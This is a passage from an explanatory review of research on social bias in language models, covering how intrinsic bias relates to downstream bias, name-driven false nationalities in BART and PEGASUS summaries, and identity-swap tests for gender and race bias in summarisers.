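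The fine-tuning data explained more than RoBERTa's association did. In a statistical model of the biography results, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in how often the program recognised women in that job relative to men. Weakening RoBERTa's association by as much as the bias reduction had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%.

Another of their experiments suggests that pretraining can do harm. They deleted all comments in the toxicity program's fine-tuning data that mentioned any of the 50 terms. If the model had been pretrained, the pattern of bias was still almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.93. The original pattern disappeared only when they removed both the comments and the pretraining. In this task, either the comments or the pretraining was enough to produce much of the bias. Cleaning up the pretrained model may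 therefore be necessary, even where it isn't sufficient.

### Why the results disagree

The two measures often concern different things, which explains part of the disagreement. A WEAT score for career and family words has little to do with whether a program recognises abuse aimed at women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero.

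In a similar experiment, Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in their intrinsic test with toxic and non-toxic ones, to match the extrinsic tests that measured toxicity. The intrinsic test's correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race stayed at 0.41, so a mismatch between the tests cannot be the whole explanation.

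Matching the measures too closely can also mislead, because a high correlation may show only that both tests use the same sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a study that had found a strong correlation after taking both measures on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, differences in one score accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other.

Noise also comes from sources other than the flawed StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items. Cao and colleagues found that some of their Wikipedia prompts about religion were themselves toxic, and filtering these out moved one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. They also found that raising GPT-2's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6% without changing the model itself or its intrinsic bias.

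Small samples make this harder to resolve. Only 12 of the 19 models could be used for the text generation task, and with 12 models a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a real but moderate relationship could easily be missed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models on the occupation task and found that some intrinsic measures, including a variant of WEAT, tracked extrinsic bias well, while CrowS-Pairs did so less well. With five models the threshold is about 0.88, so even strong correlations may be due to chance.

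Finally, fine-tuning data can overwrite an association or teach it again, as the biography experiment illustrates. This explanation matters less for summarisers that work from an instruction alone.

### Instruction-tuned models

Prompting a pretrained model doesn't change its weights as fine-tuning does, so there is more reason to expect the model's bias to carry over to a summariser that is only prompted. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) concludes that fine-tuned and prompted models behave differently enough that they should be discussed separately.

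Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. Using the WinoBias sentences about pronouns and occupations, they measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, both before and after prompting. In the intrinsic test, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible occupations. In the extrinsic test, they asked the model to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias was at least 0.94 in every model. On questions about other groups, it ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

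These figures are much higher than those in the earlier studies, but they apply to a narrower question. Both tests used the same sentences, which *Choose Your Lenses* warns about. The correlation is also between occupations within one model, so a buyer cannot use it to tell which of two models will be less biased. Nor does it measure the size of the bias. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with prompting, although the ranking of occupations hardly changed. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

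They also compared two models before and after instruction tuning and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, with slightly less bias afterwards. Several papers from 2026 agree that this stage changes little:

- *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that it leaves the relative order of demographic groups largely the same when models write with more or less expertise for different people.
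- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) finds generally modest changes in stereotyped preferences in three model families, some upwards and some downwards.
- *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines eight stages of one model's later training and finds the parts of the network linked to bias in much the same places throughout. It infers that the model learned the bias in pretraining, but had no snapshots from pretraining to check.

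Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test of the causal claim in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked three small instruction-tuned models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and recorded the difference between the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They then retrained the models to make the two answers about equally likely, and fine-tuned both the original and retrained versions to predict people's income, employment or credit risk.

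Three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness gave 27 comparisons, and fairness improved in 23 of them. The table shows the results on the income data for one measure, the difference between the shares of men and women whom the system predicted to earn over $50,000.

| Model | Difference between the two answers, before and after retraining | Difference in income predictions, before and after retraining |
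|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 |

Arzaghi and colleagues show that reducing a model's intrinsic bias can also reduce bias in the finished system, but the second effect is much smaller. Retraining removed at least 85% of the intrinsic difference in each model but no more than about 3% of the difference in predictions. The income data contain a gender disparity of their own, which the system learns again during fine-tuning. On the credit data, Llama did worse on two of the three measures after retraining. A developer who looked only at the intrinsic score would greatly overestimate the benefit.

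A strong association can also have almost no effect on decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. The models first guessed the prestige of a person's university and the type of school they had attended. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 for high status than common surnames. The models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. Gemini's scores for elite and common surnames differed by a hundredth of a point. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest effect in favour of elite surnames, which was still under a tenth of a standard deviation.

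Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence that the effects on decisions were small is stronger. In five of the models, Abdullah X could rule out a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Surnames may have had little influence because each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence.

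### When the output is text

In nearly all these experiments, the output was a label, a score or a choice between given answers. Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. and Steed et al. both warn that their findings may not extend to systems that generate text.

A classifier picks one label from a short list, so a biased association inside the model has a visible effect only if it is strong enough to change the label. A system that writes text chooses every word, often from several acceptable ones, so a slight preference that would never change a label can still affect an adjective or a job title. Pretraining also influences these choices more directly, because it trains the model to predict words. A classifier's labels are therefore a poor guide to how much bias a system might put into a paragraph.

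Generated text is also harder to score. A researcher can count a classifier's errors for each group, but a story has no correct answer to compare it with. Cao and colleagues had to use other programs to judge the tone of the generated sentences, and those programs can be biased too.

Intrinsic scores don't necessarily predict bias in generated text any better. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation bias with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The model that scored as least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than chance. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned a set of multiple-choice questions into story openings for models to continue, and the two formats gave inconsistent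 results.

Unlike a storyteller, a summariser has a document to follow, and Sivakumar and colleagues' results suggest that this could reduce bias considerably. Under prompting, the smaller Llama model's bias was 48.7% when a sentence left it unclear whom the pronoun referred to, and 7.3% when the sentence made it clear. A summariser should likewise have less room for stereotypes where its source is explicit than where the source omits a detail, such as the nationality of a person identified only by name. One study of news summarisers tested that kind of omission and found a strong correlation between the associations in the pretrained models and the errors in their summaries.

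## How associations with names become false statements in summaries

A short article describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer from Paris. BART's summary of it reads, "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) traces such errors to associations between names and countries in the pretrained model. The summary contradicted the article's statement that Lee was French, rather than filling in a missing nationality.

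The article also mentions Lee's interest in Confucian culture, which could have steered BART towards Korea whatever the name. The main experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the name.

### Changing the name and nothing else

Ladhak and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 people's Wikipedia biographies, each giving the person's full name and nationality. They replaced each name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. One paragraph is about the French sprinter Antoine Richard. When they changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART's summary described the athlete as "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although the paragraph contains nothing about his birthplace or parents.

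In this test, a summary counts as a hallucination if it replaces the nationality in the paragraph with the one associated with the new name. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that do this, out of 400 altered paragraphs sampled for each pair of countries. Other false nationalities do not count, such as calling Tsukahara Chinese when the paragraph says French.

Ladhak and colleagues tested what the pretrained models associated with the names. They gave the models the sentence "(name) is a citizen of ___" and recorded how often the right country got the highest score. Two other wordings gave similar results. The table compares these results with the hallucination rates of BART and PEGASUS after fine-tuning on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. "American" covers the United States, Cuba and Brazil.

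| Origin of the name | BART, right country in the probe | BART, hallucination rate | PEGASUS, right country in the probe | PEGASUS, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 14.33% | 2.83% | 12.33% | 0.62% |
| European | 54.50% | 13.08% | 18.50% | 1.37% |
| Asian | 71.20% | 27.10% | 44.00% | 4.57% |
| African | 35.33% | 3.66% | 15.67% | 1.60% |

When the paragraph contained an Asian name, more than a quarter of BART's summaries gave a false nationality. The averages include pairs in which the name and the biography came from the same country, which score zero by definition. Without those pairs, the Asian rate is about 29%. Korean names had the highest rate, at about 35%, followed by Japanese and Vietnamese names at 33%, while the rate for Chinese names was only 16%.

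The risk of a false nationality also depends on the combination of name and biography. European names led to this error in 21% of Asian and African biographies, but in only 6% of American and European ones. A French name in a Japanese biography produced an error 51% of the time, compared with 18% for a Chinese name in an American biography. Europeans can therefore be affected too.

### From the probe to the summary

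Ladhak and colleagues ranked the countries by how well the pretrained model matched names to them, and again by hallucination rate. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Studies of classifiers, by contrast, have mostly found weak or inconsistent links between intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

One reason for the difference is that the two tests are so similar. Both use the same people's names and concern nationality. Like the correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues found, this one is within a single model, so it cannot be used to rank summarisers. BART did score higher than PEGASUS on both tests, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

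With about 15 countries, chance would rarely produce a rank correlation above roughly 0.5. But the countries fall into a few regional clusters, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would. The match is also less close for individual countries. Ladhak and colleagues describe BART's results for Asian countries as lining up perfectly, but the probe placed 76% of Chinese names and 82% of Korean names correctly, while the Korean hallucination rate was more than twice the Chinese rate.

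Ladhak and colleagues argue that the pattern did not come from BART recognising particular people, because recognition would have produced high rates for every nationality, not mainly for Asian ones. Recognition was possible because the names belonged to real, notable people with Wikipedia pages, and BART's pretraining text included Wikipedia. When the researchers repeated the test with names from another source, the rates were 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese.

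This check only partly supports them. The Vietnamese results are identical to those from the first experiment for every country, so they add no independent evidence. The German and French rates had been about 12% and 18% with names from Wikipedia, so recognition may account for much of the European rate. But the Chinese rate went up, which recognition cannot explain.

### What fine-tuning changed

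XSum may have made the problem worse. Its summaries often contain facts missing from the articles, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add things. Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on two cleaner collections, one from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and the other from the *New York Times*. Hallucination rates fell below 10%, but the rank correlation with the probe rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

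They also varied how much of BART the fine-tuning could change, using XSum each time. Standard fine-tuning adjusts every number in the network. The adapter version adds small new layers and trains only those, and the third version trains only the last layer of the decoder. The second column of the table shows the average length, in tokens, of the passages each summariser copied from the source.

| What the training changed | Average copied passage | American | European | Asian | African | Overall |
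|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 2.05 | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% | 12.87% |
| Adapters only | 1.72 | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% | 6.71% |
| Last decoder layer only | 4.67 | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% | 4.55% |

Hallucination fell by about half with adapters and by nearly two-thirds with the last layer alone, but the pattern across nationalities stayed much the same. Asian names always had the highest rate and European names the second highest. In the last-layer version, the Asian rate was almost four times the European rate instead of twice. A developer who checked only the overall rate would see a large improvement and could miss that most of the remaining errors concerned the same people.

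These results are surprising because lighter fine-tuning leaves more of the pretrained network unchanged, so it might be expected to preserve any bias that comes from pretraining. One explanation is that pretraining supplies the link between Tsukahara and Japan, while fine-tuning on XSum teaches the summariser how freely to add background that the article lacks. Lighter fine-tuning would then make the summariser add less background without changing which facts it tends to add.

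The experiment by Ladhak and colleagues does not prove that associations in the pretrained model cause the false statements in summaries. It tested only for a correlation, because they never altered the associations to see whether the summaries changed. All three fine-tuning collections are also English-language news from Britain and the United States, and they could share some of the same associations.

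### The source against the expectation

When the decoder chooses its next word for the Tsukahara paragraph, the word "French" in the source makes "France" more likely, while the name makes "Japan" more likely. The summary gives a false nationality when the learned association with the name has a stronger effect than the source text.

Xu and Durrett's method of hiding the document can help to show which of the two produced a particular word. They measured how far the prediction moves when the document is hidden:

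distance = sum over all words of |probability with the document − probability without it|

The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. One of their examples is a BART summary of a story about the London mayoral election, which mentions David Cameron and Sadiq Khan. After "Sadiq", the pretrained model without the article and the full summariser with it both gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99, so the article made almost no difference. After "David", the probability of "Cameron" was 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it, a distance of at least 1.96, so this word depended on the source.

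A researcher could apply the same test to Jung Lee by hiding the article and checking how likely the pretrained model is to write "South Korea" after "Jung Lee is one of". If the model already favoured "South Korea", the learned association would be enough to explain the error. Ladhak and colleagues did not run this test, so the cause of any single error in their summaries can only be inferred from the overall pattern.

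Xu and Durrett's results make the explanation more plausible because names depend unusually often on pretraining. Proper nouns made up 14.3% of all tokens in the XSum summaries, but 37.0% of those that only the pretrained model could predict without the document. However, if a model predicts the same word without the document, this shows only that the document wasn't necessary, and the full summariser may still have used it.

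Learned expectations can even lead a summariser to replace a name. When Steen and Markert changed the names in news articles, some summaries restored the original name, although it no longer appeared in the text. They also found summaries that added first names the article had not given, and people with some connection to the time of the original story.

Researchers have looked for the parts of a network that determine whether a summary follows the document or the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which some components seemed to promote one or the other, but could switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. A developer therefore can't count on removing the problem by turning off a single component.

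### Copying as a brake

PEGASUS copied passages of about 8.5 tokens on average, compared with 2 for BART, and its hallucination rate for Asian names was about a sixth of BART's. Copying a sentence preserves the nationality it states and leaves the model fewer words to choose. However, PEGASUS also had weaker associations in the probe, which could also explain its lower rate.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, compare the same pretrained model on different collections of articles. They replaced names of people, places and organisations that the model already expected, both in the articles and in the human-written summaries. They then measured how much less probable the model found the replacement than the original, although the article supported each equally well. In one version of the test, the drop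 for PEGASUS was 0.734 on XSum but 0.451 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Song and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller for CNN and *Daily Mail* because those summaries stay closer to the wording of the source. The drop also tended to be larger when the replacement was less likely in context.

Copying has a similar effect in general models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed a model passages that contradicted facts about which it had given consistent answers. The contradictions affected tasks in which the model had to answer in other words, but hardly affected one in which it only had to copy out the relevant sentence. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that one method of prompting models to reuse more of the source's wording raised faithfulness scores by 10.9% to 19.1% over the alternatives.

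Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because Ladhak and colleagues' adapter version copied slightly less than the standard one and still halved the hallucination rate. Copying also has a drawback, since the last-layer version copied the most of the three and its summaries overlapped least with human-written ones. And copying protects only the facts that the summariser copies, not those it leaves out.

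### Names are evidence, but not about one person

Names often do indicate nationality or race, so a model's associations with them are not simply prejudice. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave a name and a list of 99 nationalities to GPT-4.1-mini, which chose correctly for about 76% of names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported, and found them up to 84.7% accurate.

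A summariser does not need to guess a person's nationality when the source states it, as every paragraph in Ladhak and colleagues' test did. When the source gives only a name, even a correct guess is a hallucination. Inoshita points out that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and that migration and international marriage weaken the link between name and nationality. A rule that works for most people with a name will therefore be wrong for many immigrants and their children. A summary that calls Jung Lee South Korean, for example, contradicts the nationality given in the article.

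Another objection is that swapping a name into someone else's biography creates an unusual text, which models may trust less than a natural one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments on question answering. In one, researchers had swapped a name into a passage, and models kept to their learned answer 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passage was fluent, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Real biographies of French people with Japanese names may therefore produce fewer errors than the swapped ones did.

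The hallucination rate for African names was close to the American rate and far below the European one, which rules out the explanation that summarisers misdescribe anyone whose name is not Western. The probe is also an imprecise guide to hallucination rates. BART placed African names correctly more than twice as often as American ones, yet their hallucination rates differed by less than a percentage point. In PEGASUS, African names had a slightly higher hallucination rate than European ones despite a lower probe score.

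Results also differed within Africa, where Nigerian names led to a false Nigerian nationality in about 10% of BART's summaries, while Tanzanian names never led to a Tanzanian one. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that a name may point less clearly to one country if several share its language, as Kenya and Tanzania share Swahili. They also suggest that Asian names may be easier to identify from their spelling, or that the pretraining text may stereotype Asian people. The definition of the error could also contribute, because a summary that called someone with a Tanzanian name Kenyan would not count. The sample has too few countries to separate these explanations, and it provides no evidence about nationalities it did not include.

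### The same conflict in newer models

BART and PEGASUS are old models, and *AdvSumm* repeated the name test in 2025. Its BART summariser, also fine-tuned on XSum, had an overall rate of 5.61%, less than half of the original 12.87%, so the rate can evidently differ a great deal between two versions of the same model. The name groups stayed in the same order, with rates of 13.41% for Asian names, 7.55% for European, 0.92% for African and 0.84% for American. Flan-T5, a small model with instruction tuning, had an overall rate of only 0.76%, but its rate for Asian names was still 2.39%, about four times the rate for European names. The two studies share an author and a dataset, so the second is not fully independent.

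Evidence on current general models is mixed and comes from related tasks. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and instructed it to answer only from the passage it was given. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted what it had learned in an implausible way than when the two agreed, the largest gap of any model they tested. But some passages were very strange, such as one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. A French writer named Jung Lee is far less improbable, so the figure probably overstates the risk of errors about nationality.

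Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found a much smaller effect. They asked nine open-weight models to express short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects in a few sentences. Some facts were true, some had names, places or dates swapped to make them false, and some involved invented entities. On a scale of 1 to 5, the models' sentences scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness when the facts were false than when they were true.

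Another AI model, Kimi K3, gave these scores. When Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, the difference was 0.18, but DeepSeek's scores agreed less well with those of human raters. Even the smaller difference may be partly due to the scoring model, because Kimi's scores, compared with the human raters', were more generous for true facts than for false ones.

This result is reassuring, but less so for names than it seems. Kochelka and colleagues chose obscure local facts, and even the best model correctly sorted them into true, false and invented only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models often had little learned knowledge for the input to contradict, whereas their association between a name and a country can be strong. An average can also hide rare but serious errors. If one summary in 80 scored 1 instead of 5 and the rest scored 5, the average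 would drop by just 0.05. Llama 4 Scout made errors of this kind. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the true date, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value exactly as given.

Names can also trigger stereotypes when a text doesn't state anyone's nationality. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) took questions about people from two countries and replaced the nationalities with first names typical of each country. One question is whether Santhosh's or Hussein's family home is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". With names in place of nationalities, GPT-4o's error rate was 68% of its original level, and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini was 76%. Removing explicit labels from a document would therefore reduce this kind of bias without eliminating it.

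Models do not distort nationality in every task, however. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 factual questions about people's names. About two-thirds were wrong, but the apparent origins of the names GPT-4o gave largely matched those of the correct answers. For example, it did not often replace Japanese names with English ones. Its accuracy did vary considerably between groups. The questions required GPT-4o to get from a fact to a name, the reverse of Ladhak and colleagues' test, so the results do not show whether it would keep a stated nationality when the name suggests another.

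## Testing a summariser by swapping the identities in a document

Ladhak and colleagues found false nationalities by changing only the name in a biography. The same method, an identity-swap test, works for any group that a name, pronoun or title can signal. The tester runs a summariser on two copies of a document that differ only in such a marker and compares the summaries. In the item about the Northgate bus depot, "Amina Yusuf" would become "Ahmed Yusuf" and "she" would become "he". If the summariser dropped Amina's job title but kept Ahmed's, and this happened repeatedly in other documents, the marker would have to be the cause.

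### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, supply the idea behind the test. They call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the system's output, and y is any value it could take. A is the person's group, which is a in reality and a′ in the imagined case. X is everything else on record about the person, and U is the background facts that nothing on the record influences. Given what we know about the person, every possible output must be as likely with the real group as with the imagined one.

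Applying the definition means inferring the background facts from the person's record, changing the person's group, updating everything that depends on it, and recomputing the output. This requires a causal model, an account of what influences what, which Kusner and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than others. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. This is unfair under the definition, because changing a person's race would change their chance of owning a red car, and so their price.

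An identity swap would miss this. If the race on the insurance form is changed but the car is still red, the price stays the same. Likewise, if Amina Yusuf had been a man, the depot might have promoted him sooner and the reporter might have quoted him at greater length, but a swap leaves those parts of the article unchanged. For a summariser this is mostly an advantage, since its job is to report the article it has. However, a summariser that passes the test can still repeat any unfairness that was already in the source.

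The definition also compares probabilities, not single outputs. Many models produce a different summary each time they run, so a difference between two summaries is weak evidence of bias.

### Building balanced articles

Ordinary news is poorly suited to measuring a summariser's bias. Steen and Markert wrote a deliberately sexist summariser, and it scored as less biased than one that ignores gender, even after they corrected for the share of male words in the articles.

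The correction fails because gender and topic are correlated. In CNN/DM, the collection from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 14% of the gendered words in sports stories are female, compared with 49% in family stories. In XSum, the BBC collection, the figures are 14% and 36%.

Steen and Markert therefore altered real articles to make them balanced. They took 683 newswire articles, from the *Wall Street Journal* and the Chinese agency Xinhua, in which human annotators had already marked which names and pronouns refer to the same person. A program replaced first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and left surnames and almost everything else unchanged. The researchers decided against selecting a balanced subset of real articles, because they would have had to know in advance which biases to balance, and against having a language model write the articles, because its own biases would get into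 them.

They made 20 versions of each article, 13,660 documents in all, in which half the people are men and half are women. The versions come in pairs with the genders reversed, so a company chairman who is a man in one is a woman in the other. They also made a second set of the same size, in which everyone in a document has the same gender.

### Scoring the summaries

Inclusion bias means that a person's group affects whether the summary mentions them. For each group, the tester finds the probability p that a person in the document also appears in the summary, and converts it to odds, p / (1 − p). The score compares the group with the higher odds to the group with the lower odds:

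inclusion score = higher odds / lower odds − 1

Suppose men appear with a probability of 0.6 and women with a probability of 0.5. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for men and 0.5/0.5, or 1.0, for women. The score is 1.5/1.0 − 1 = 0.5. A summariser that treats the groups alike scores 0, but because the score cannot be negative, chance will usually push it slightly above 0. The score doesn't show which group the summariser favours.

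Hallucination bias means that the people a summariser invents belong disproportionately to one group. The source offers no guide to how many invented people should be men, so Steen and Markert compare the result with an even split:

hallucination score = |male share of invented people − 0.5|

The version of BART fine-tuned on CNN/DM added 238 male names and 29 female names that were not in the articles. The male share is 238/267, or 0.89, so the score is 0.39. The highest possible score is 0.5, when all the added names are of the same gender. The score measures only the balance between male and female names, not how often the summariser adds names.

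Distinguishability measures whether the summaries differ in any way at all. It uses the documents in which everyone has the same gender. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones, the tester checks whether each summary is more similar, on average, to the other summaries of versions with that gender than to summaries of versions with the opposite gender:

distinguishability = 2 × share of summaries more similar to their own group − 1

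If the gender made no difference, about half the summaries would be more similar to their own group than to the other, and the score would be about 0. If 60% of them were, the score would be 0.2. A high score doesn't necessarily mean harm, because the differences may be trivial.

### Who gets mentioned and who gets invented

Steen and Markert tested BART and PEGASUS, each fine-tuned on either CNN/DM or XSum, and three sizes of Llama 2, a general chat model. The distinguishability scores in the table compare summaries by their word counts.

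| Summariser | Inclusion score | Hallucination score | Share of named people who were invented | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 4.7% | 0.21 |
| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 0.37 | 51.3% | 0.24 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DM | 0.03 | 0.38 | 3.3% | 0.15 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.01 | 0.31 | 33.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 3.0% | 0.09 |
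| Llama 2, 70B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.2% | 0.07 |

Gender had almost no effect on who appeared in the summaries. The highest inclusion score was only 0.04, which means that if 200 out of 1,000 people of one gender appeared, about 206 out of 1,000 of the other would.

News articles may be an easy test, however, because they usually put the most important facts first, and a summariser that relies on the opening sentences has few chances to favour anyone. Steen and Markert warn that bias in selection could appear in harder tasks, such as summarising several documents at once.

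In every case, most of the invented people were men. The exact scores are uncertain because a summariser often made the same mistake in several versions of an article. For PEGASUS on CNN/DM, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.50, but none of the intervals comes close to 0.

How much this matters depends on how often a summariser invents people. Llama 2 70B had a higher hallucination score than BART on XSum, but only about one in 80 of the people it named was invented, compared with half for BART. These rates may be somewhat high, because a manual check of 40 names that the program had flagged as invented found that the article supported 13 of them. Only two of the 13 had been given a gender, so these errors have little effect on the hallucination scores.

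### Where the invented men came from

Llama 2 mostly added political figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Steen and Markert attribute this part of the skew to the news of the time, which was mainly about men. The original surnames might also have given the models a clue to the real people in each story, but the hallucination scores still ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 when the researchers changed the surnames as well.

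BART and PEGASUS also wrongly credited articles to journalists who had nothing to do with them. The versions fine-tuned on CNN/DM named CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum, and those fine-tuned on XSum named BBC contributors. BART fine-tuned on XSum named Farai Sevenzo 352 times.

Both versions of BART started from the same pretrained model, so the difference in the names they added must come from fine-tuning. A skew towards men in the summaries therefore does not always come from pretraining. A developer could reduce this kind of error by removing bylines from the fine-tuning data, without changing the pretrained model.

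The even split is also a questionable standard for invented people. A model that guessed the names of world leaders in 1990 would mostly produce men's names, which would often fit the period. But the names are errors whoever they belong to, and a reader of many such summaries would see even more men than the news contained.

BART on XSum had the highest distinguishability score. To find out whether its summaries were worse for one gender, Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5 rate them for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.30 for documents about men and 4.37 for documents about women, and the other summarisers showed smaller differences.

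Reading the summaries showed, as the ratings had not, that BART on XSum sometimes described a woman taking up a powerful position as the "first woman" (12 times) or the "first female" (11 times) to hold it. The summaries included "first man" once and "first male" never. Twenty-three cases are few among thousands of summaries, but each one adds an unsupported claim and presents a woman in power as an exception. An automatic score would probably miss this, because the rest of the summary can be good.

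### Race, and checks on the method

To test for racial bias, Steen and Markert replaced both first names and surnames with names typical of Black or white Americans. They had fewer suitable names, which limited the test to 12,240 documents. Six of the seven summarisers had inclusion scores of 0.04 or less. BART on XSum scored 0.17, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29, and favoured people with Black-associated names. Steen and Markert found no clear additional effect when they combined race with gender. They did not calculate a hallucination score for race, because they would have needed a program to guess people's race from their names.

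A test that finds almost no bias in selection might be unable to detect it. To check this, Steen and Markert told Llama 2 13B to focus particularly on the women in each text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, so the test can detect a strong bias. The check does not show how small a bias the test could detect, but the narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.00 to 0.03 for the 70B model, rule out a large one.

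The altered articles may also have been unnatural. The program did not change words such as "chairman", so some contained phrases like "Chairman Diane Sasser". The researchers corrected such words by hand in 100 articles and repeated the test. Inclusion scores barely changed, but distinguishability rose for most summarisers (from 0.10 to 0.26 for Llama 2 70B). Some increase is expected, since a summary may now repeat "chairwoman" from its source.

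### Newer models

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) used the same measures on eight newer models, as part of a larger comparison of bias in nine areas of use. They took one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles and asked for one-sentence summaries. The table includes a score for how far the balance of gendered words, such as "he" and "mother", is skewed.

| Model | Gendered words | Inclusion score | Hallucination score |
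|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |

The overall pattern is the same as in the older models, with low scores for inclusion and high scores for hallucination. The differences between models are harder to interpret because Mekky and colleagues used two versions of each article instead of 20, and one sentence has room for very few names. They also give no confidence intervals for these scores.

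Claude's hallucination score of 0.500 is the maximum, but by Steen and Markert's formula it means only that all the invented people whose gender the program could identify had the same gender. If there were four such people, a model with no preference would get this score by chance one time in eight. Mekky and colleagues treat the score as a sign of poor factual reliability, but without the number of invented names, readers cannot tell from it whether Claude had a serious problem or almost none.

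Mekky and colleagues rate bias in news summaries as a mild harm, and give it a third of the weight they give bias in medicine, law or hiring, because readers can usually check the original article. They add that the rating should depend on how people use a system. Bias in summaries of care records, which other researchers have tested for with the same kind of swap, would deserve a higher rating.

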